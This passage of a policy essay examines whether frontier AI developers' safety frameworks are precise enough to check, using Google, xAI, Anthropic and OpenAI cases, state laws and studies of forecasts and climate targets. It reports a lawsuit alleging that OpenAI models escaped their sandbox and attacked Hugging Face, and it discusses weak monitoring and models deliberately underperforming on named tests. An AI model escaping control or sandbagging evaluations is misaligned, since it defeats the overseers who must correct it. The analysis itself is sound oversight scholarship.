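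The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any evaluations of the Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, Google said that it had carried out additional evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a document describing a model and its test results). Gallagher infers that the update had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible, though the timing alone does not prove it.

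The quoted clause gives no test for "meaningful" or "new" in "meaningful new capabilities". A capability could count as new if the model can now solve problems that it previously could not, or only if it is an entirely different kind of ability. The second half of the clause is easier to apply, since a rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% seems to meet almost any definition of a "material increase in performance".

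Google could still object that part of the gap may come from the extra time Deep Think spends on each question, in which case the right comparison is with the previous version of Deep Think. A better score on puzzles also does not necessarily mean that a model is more dangerous, but the clause refers to performance in general. An increase would be a reason to run the evaluations, which are how Google would find out whether the danger had grown.

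Google's second answer depends on the facts rather than on the meaning of the clause. If Google ran new evaluations before the launch, it complied with the clause, whether or not the increase was "material". The quoted words do not require Google to publish the results, so nobody outside the company could show a breach. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the matter.

Gallagher's account of xAI shows that it is much easier to argue that a company broke a rule when the rule contains a number. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The score was clearly over the limit, so xAI had to argue that the limit did not cover a model built for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, which could reflect real progress or the kind of adjustment to a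 precise rule that contract theorists warn about.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic made a factual claim rather than a promise. It said the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR reviewed the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

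METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for falsifiability because a favourable result supports a claim only if the methods would probably have given a different result if the claim were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods return "low" for 95% of low-risk models and 80% of high-risk ones, a "low" result should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 17%. If they return "low" for just 10% of high-risk models, the same result should reduce it to about 3%. The published claim would be the same in both cases. A company using the weaker methods could report a low risk every year in good faith, and its reports would contain little information.

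METR's reason for agreeing is easier to test than the claim itself, because researchers can measure what a model can do. But if limited ability keeps the risk low, a more capable model could remove that protection, so readers could not assume that the previous year's conclusion still held. Better safeguards might protect for longer, but METR was less persuaded by the evidence for them.

The boundary of "low" was also unclear. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" but noted that the evidence could still support "very low". If the same evidence fits both labels, a critic cannot use it to show that either is wrong.

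METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed a section on models that automate AI research in an earlier Anthropic report. It then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public text, so an outside reviewer may influence what a company publishes as well as assess it.

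### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also publish a report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Another dispute like the one over Deep Think could depend on whether the model counts as "substantially modified".

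New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the terms of New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's requirement for independent audits of developers, the first such requirement in any state. In the European Union, the AI Act sets developers' duties, and developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The EU gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

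| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
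| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the code adopt a framework | Inspection of models, limits on sale, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets a developer decide most of what its framework says, then penalises the developer for not following it. A lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 could lead to a fine of up to $1 million if the deadline were in the company's legal framework. A developer that had promised tests "at appropriate intervals" would have no lapse to disclose. A cautious lawyer would therefore choose the vaguer wording, much as the safe harbor encourages companies to write broad warnings.

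The size of the fine limits this incentive. Gallagher argues that $1 million is too little to deter a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion. If so, the fine also gives the company little reason to rewrite its framework. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may matter more to the drafters.

An auditor can see test results and internal records that the public cannot, but can only compare them with what the company promised. A company that made a vague promise will therefore pass easily. The EU's code leaves less room for vague promises because it requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers.

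### Signs of looser drafting in 2026

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with defined levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. If that is accurate, Anthropic made its most detailed promises in the document whose breach would be hardest to penalise. OpenAI similarly separates its legal duties, which are in its Frontier Governance Framework, from its Preparedness Framework.

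The Codex dispute may be another example of the law encouraging a company to clarify its commitments, although OpenAI would have needed to answer the Midas Project anyway. Five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI put its narrower reading of the misalignment requirement on record and promised to make it more explicit in future versions of its framework. By August it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios. Adding the condition about autonomy would make the requirement clearer but less demanding.

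These examples show that companies have responded to the law, but they are weak evidence that it made safety commitments vaguer. They involve only two companies, and the description of Anthropic's document comes from a group that campaigns against such practices. Companies may also write a separate legal document simply because SB 53 has its own definitions and list of required contents. A better test would score how specific several developers are about the same risk in their legal and voluntary documents over a few years. If the law rewards vagueness, the legal documents should be consistently less specific.

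Keeping the details in a voluntary document may not protect a company. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. A claim under the unfair competition law can rest on the breach of another law, so SB 53 could still be relevant. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed signs that its models had escaped.

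The state calls these assurances deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the state wins, lawyers will have a reason to remove definite assurances from blog posts and system cards as well as from legal frameworks, though companies could also make sure their assurances are true.

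The attack also exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report it. The law's reporting duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. One executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule might help protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford to comply. Whatever the motive, a developer cannot loosen a legal duty by changing its own framework.

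California can also ask for more precise frameworks under the existing law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists the level of detail required in a framework as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. If the state accepts a vague framework from one developer, the others will have little reason to file a more precise one.

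## Which features make a commitment checkable

If California asked developers for more precise frameworks, it could ask for eight features that make a commitment easier to check. The table matches each feature with the fault it mainly fixes: terms without a clear boundary, generic wording, discretionary language, or facts that outsiders cannot see.

| Feature | Fault it mainly repairs | Main cost |
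|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Unclear boundary | The number may turn out to be wrong |
| Required action | Discretionary language | The company must act even when it sees no point |
| Deadline | Discretionary language | Rushed work or a delayed launch |
| Named decision-maker | Generic wording | One person or committee takes the blame |
| Published evidence | Hidden facts | Attackers and competitors can read it too |
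| Outside checker | Hidden facts | Money, staff time and trade secrets |
| Dated change log | Hidden facts | Every retreat is on record |
| Stated consequence | Discretionary language | The company cannot overlook a harmless lapse |

xAI's 50% limit on lying and Anthropic's three-day delay in testing show that a number or a deadline can expose a lapse. But single cases do not show how often that happens, or whether it makes companies behave better.

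The case for naming a decision-maker rests more on argument than on evidence, and naming someone does not by itself restrain them. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, can still overrule his safety advisers even though readers of the company's framework know he has that power.

Stronger evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have compared large numbers of forecasts and promises with what happened.

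### How much accuracy words lose

If a developer replaces "low risk" with a percentage, readers can score it, but the percentage is only useful if it contains real information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether forecasters' exact figures contain such information, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

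The volunteers had given percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the middle of a broader band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead. With three bands, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The researchers then compared the errors before and after rounding, using the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 (0.4²) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6²) if it does not.

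| Scale after rounding | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Top 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases with official ranges, from "remote" to "almost certain" | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we judge that it will" or "will not" | 31% | 562% |

The figures for the best forecasters are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. If one of them gives an event a 3% chance and it does not happen, the score is 0.0009. Rounding to three bands changes the 3% to 16.7% and raises the score to 0.028, about 31 times as much. On the typical question, the three-band scale still increased these forecasters' error by 55%.

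A developer can be informative without giving exact percentages, since seven phrases with defined ranges lose very little information. Undefined phrases are riskier because readers can misread them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the invasion had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

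The result applies best to predictions that someone can score within months, such as the chance that a developer's next model reaches a capability threshold or that outside testers get past its safeguards within 90 days. The volunteers in the study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed and, unlike developers, had no product to sell.

The evidence for using precise probabilities applies less well to the chance of a catastrophe. For forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, rounding to seven equal bands slightly improved the accuracy of forecasters as a whole on the typical question, but it made the best forecasters much less accurate. Fine distinctions between small probabilities therefore seem valuable only when the forecaster is good at making them, and no developer has a record of catastrophe forecasts that would show whether it has that skill.

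### Choosing the test before seeing the result

A number can also mislead if the company decides which number counts after seeing the results. To prevent this in medical trials, researchers enter each trial in a public, dated register and name its main outcome before they recruit patients. If they test a useless drug and measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance of a false success is only 5% if they have to name a single outcome in advance.

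A safety team, by contrast, would be tempted to choose a test that finds nothing. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the developer chooses the decisive test after seeing the results, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that the model passed. If it names the test beforehand, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If it promises beforehand to act on a failure in any of the five, the chance that the model passes them all is about 1 in 3,000. Real tests share blind spots, so the last figure is too low. The calculation supports registering tests in advance, but it doesn't measure what registration has achieved.

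Registration limits a developer's freedom to use better tests as they appear, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024. A test for AI models can be out of date within months, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. A register for each model would work better than a list in a policy, because the developer could replace a test at any time before running it, as long as the old entry and the date of the change stayed visible.

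### What happened to climate targets for 2020

Companies choose and announce emissions targets voluntarily, as they do safety frameworks, but emissions targets have a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) looked at 1,041 companies that had reported targets ending in 2020 to an international survey run by CDP, a disclosure organisation. The targets had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

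| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the end | 320 | 31% |

The last group kept answering the survey but stopped mentioning the target, which they had not met. Finnair's 2020 target, for instance, was missing from its financial statements that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

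As a group, these companies had cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets, and some had moved to more ambitious goals, so not all of them were hiding a failure. But targets for total emissions could be checked against the companies' own figures, and 63% of the companies with such targets would have missed them.

Few people noticed the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies disclosed the failure in them. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, trading or shareholder proposals, and almost none in environmental ratings, although one rating agency marked down companies that had missed easy targets. Announcing a target had improved companies' ratings and made their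 media coverage more favorable, so a company could benefit from announcing a target and face no penalty for missing it.

Kraft Heinz and FedEx may be exceptions. Headlines reported their failures, and over roughly the next two weeks their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused this. If they did, investors penalized companies that had been honest.

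The number and the date let three researchers classify a thousand targets as met, missed or disappeared, but most of the targets came with no duty to report the outcome. General disclosure rules did not solve this problem. Targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Companies under more scrutiny may prefer dropping a target to missing it, though reports of success may also be less reliable where disclosure is voluntary. Jiang and colleagues suggest fixed dates for announcing results, like those for company earnings.

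Two differences affect how far this applies to AI. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, and several watchdogs read everything they publish, so a broken promise is more likely to attract attention than Finnair's was. But a promise to act if a model becomes dangerous, unlike an emissions target, has no set date when anyone can check it, unless the developer agrees to report on it regularly. The study also relies on companies' own reports, and the pandemic affected emissions in the final year.

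### Rewriting a real provision

Google's framework, as Gallagher quoted it in the dispute over Deep Think, calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The table adds one feature at a time to this commitment. The figures are illustrative, and Google might have good reasons to choose others.

| Feature | Added wording | Flexibility lost |
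|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "An update counts if it scores at least 10 percentage points above the last version we evaluated on any of five named public tests" | Google must act on harmless gains, such as better puzzle-solving |
| Action | "We will run every test in our framework on the updated model, with as much reasoning time as users get" | It cannot rely on results from an older model |
| Deadline | "We will finish before any customer can use the update" | A slow test holds up the launch |
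| Decision-maker | "The head of safety must approve the release" | The product team cannot approve its own launch |
| Evidence | "We will publish the results within 30 days of release" | Google cannot keep an awkward result private |
| Outside checker | "An independent evaluator will confirm that we tested the model we released" | Google must give outsiders access |
| Change log | "We will announce any change to this rule 30 days before it applies" | It cannot drop the rule in the week of a launch |
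| Consequence | "If the results are late, we will withdraw the update until we publish them" | Customers may lose a safe product over paperwork |

The first four changes make the rule much clearer. Anyone could run the public tests and see that the update had triggered the rule, but an outsider still could not tell whether Google had then done what it promised. The fifth change lets outsiders check this. Google released the Deep Think update on 12 February 2026, so a reader who found no results by 14 March would have identified a breach without any help from Google.

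Google might well have passed if the model card it published a week later described the model behind Deep Think and covered all the tests. The outside checker matters for a different breach, in which the company publishes results on time but for the wrong model.

Google could still keep its original phrase by adding "or any other material increase in performance" after the list of tests, much as Thomas recommends combining vague terms with precise examples. The exact trigger would set a minimum that outsiders can enforce, and the vague one would cover dangers that the five tests miss.

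### Fourteen days that nobody outside can count

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that sets an exact waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up the creation of the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the rule, which Anthropic calls "an experiment", and considers the wait absurdly short. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

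Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March and releases it on 20 April. Its researchers should not use the model for capabilities work until 15 March. The public sees only the April date, so it cannot tell when training ended or whether the researchers started using the model on 2 March or 16 March. The end of training is also partly a matter of definition, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run.

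The type of research is even harder to check. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, but a tool that finds errors in training data could make the next model both safer and more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. The post adds that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days, logging which jobs used the model or publishing the log.

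METR might be able to do some of this. Six of its employees work in Anthropic's offices with access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei's proposed law would also have such evaluators verify that a company's safety controls work as described. If Anthropic gave METR the date training ended and a record of who used the model for what, METR could publish a one-line confirmation that revealed almost nothing about the model. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, and this would be an easy way to start.

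Arms control negotiators have often dealt with the same problem by limiting only what the other side could see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives the example of the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. A rule limited to what outsiders can see would therefore leave out most of what worries Amodei. Inspections would probably work better here than a more visible target.

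### Objections to exact measures

The 14-day rule also shows how an exact number can measure the wrong thing. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) puts the delay at about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work, if the rule stays in force throughout.

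Both estimates depend on very uncertain assumptions, and they do not confirm each other because they come from the same group's forecasting model. Still, Amodei had written in September of the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two", and Anthropic could comply perfectly while gaining only a small fraction of that time. Checking whether a company kept its promise does not establish whether the promise was useful.

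The rewritten Google provision has a similar weakness. A model that scores 93% on a public test cannot gain 10 points, so an update that raises the score to 99% would not trigger new evaluations, even though it removes six-sevenths of the errors. Google would need to replace tests once models score too high to gain 10 points, which is another reason to keep a dated log and the general phrase.

Companies can also game a numerical threshold. If the trigger compared each update with the one before it, Google could release two updates that each added 6 points and never have to run an evaluation. Comparing each update with the last version Google *evaluated* would prevent this, but a developer could still, for example, train a model to do badly on the five named tests or avoid running them. Letting an outside evaluator choose some of the tests, and keep them secret until the model is finished,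 would make this harder but would also make the rule less predictable for the company.

A yes-or-no question, such as whether a company published its results by 14 March, is much harder to game than a long report that argues a case. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and he may be right about long reports of that kind. Exact rules work best for conduct that leaves a record. Judging how dangerous a model is will require an expert who can disagree with the company.

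The objection about hazardous detail is the hardest to answer by better drafting. If a biological threshold listed the exact laboratory steps a model must not help with, an attacker could learn from it which steps matter. This is partly why, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic shows some evidence only to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. A developer could also give an evaluator the confidential threshold before training begins, so that the developer could not quietly change it afterwards. The public would learn only whether the model had crossed the threshold.

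Outside evaluation requires readers to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which helps only if the evaluator is free to report what it finds. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a November report on how fast its models were improving. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators have also had less access than the "employee-like" access developers promised, because developers have intellectual property to protect. A developer could make redactions less misleading by letting the evaluator say, for each one, whether the missing passage would change a reader's conclusion.
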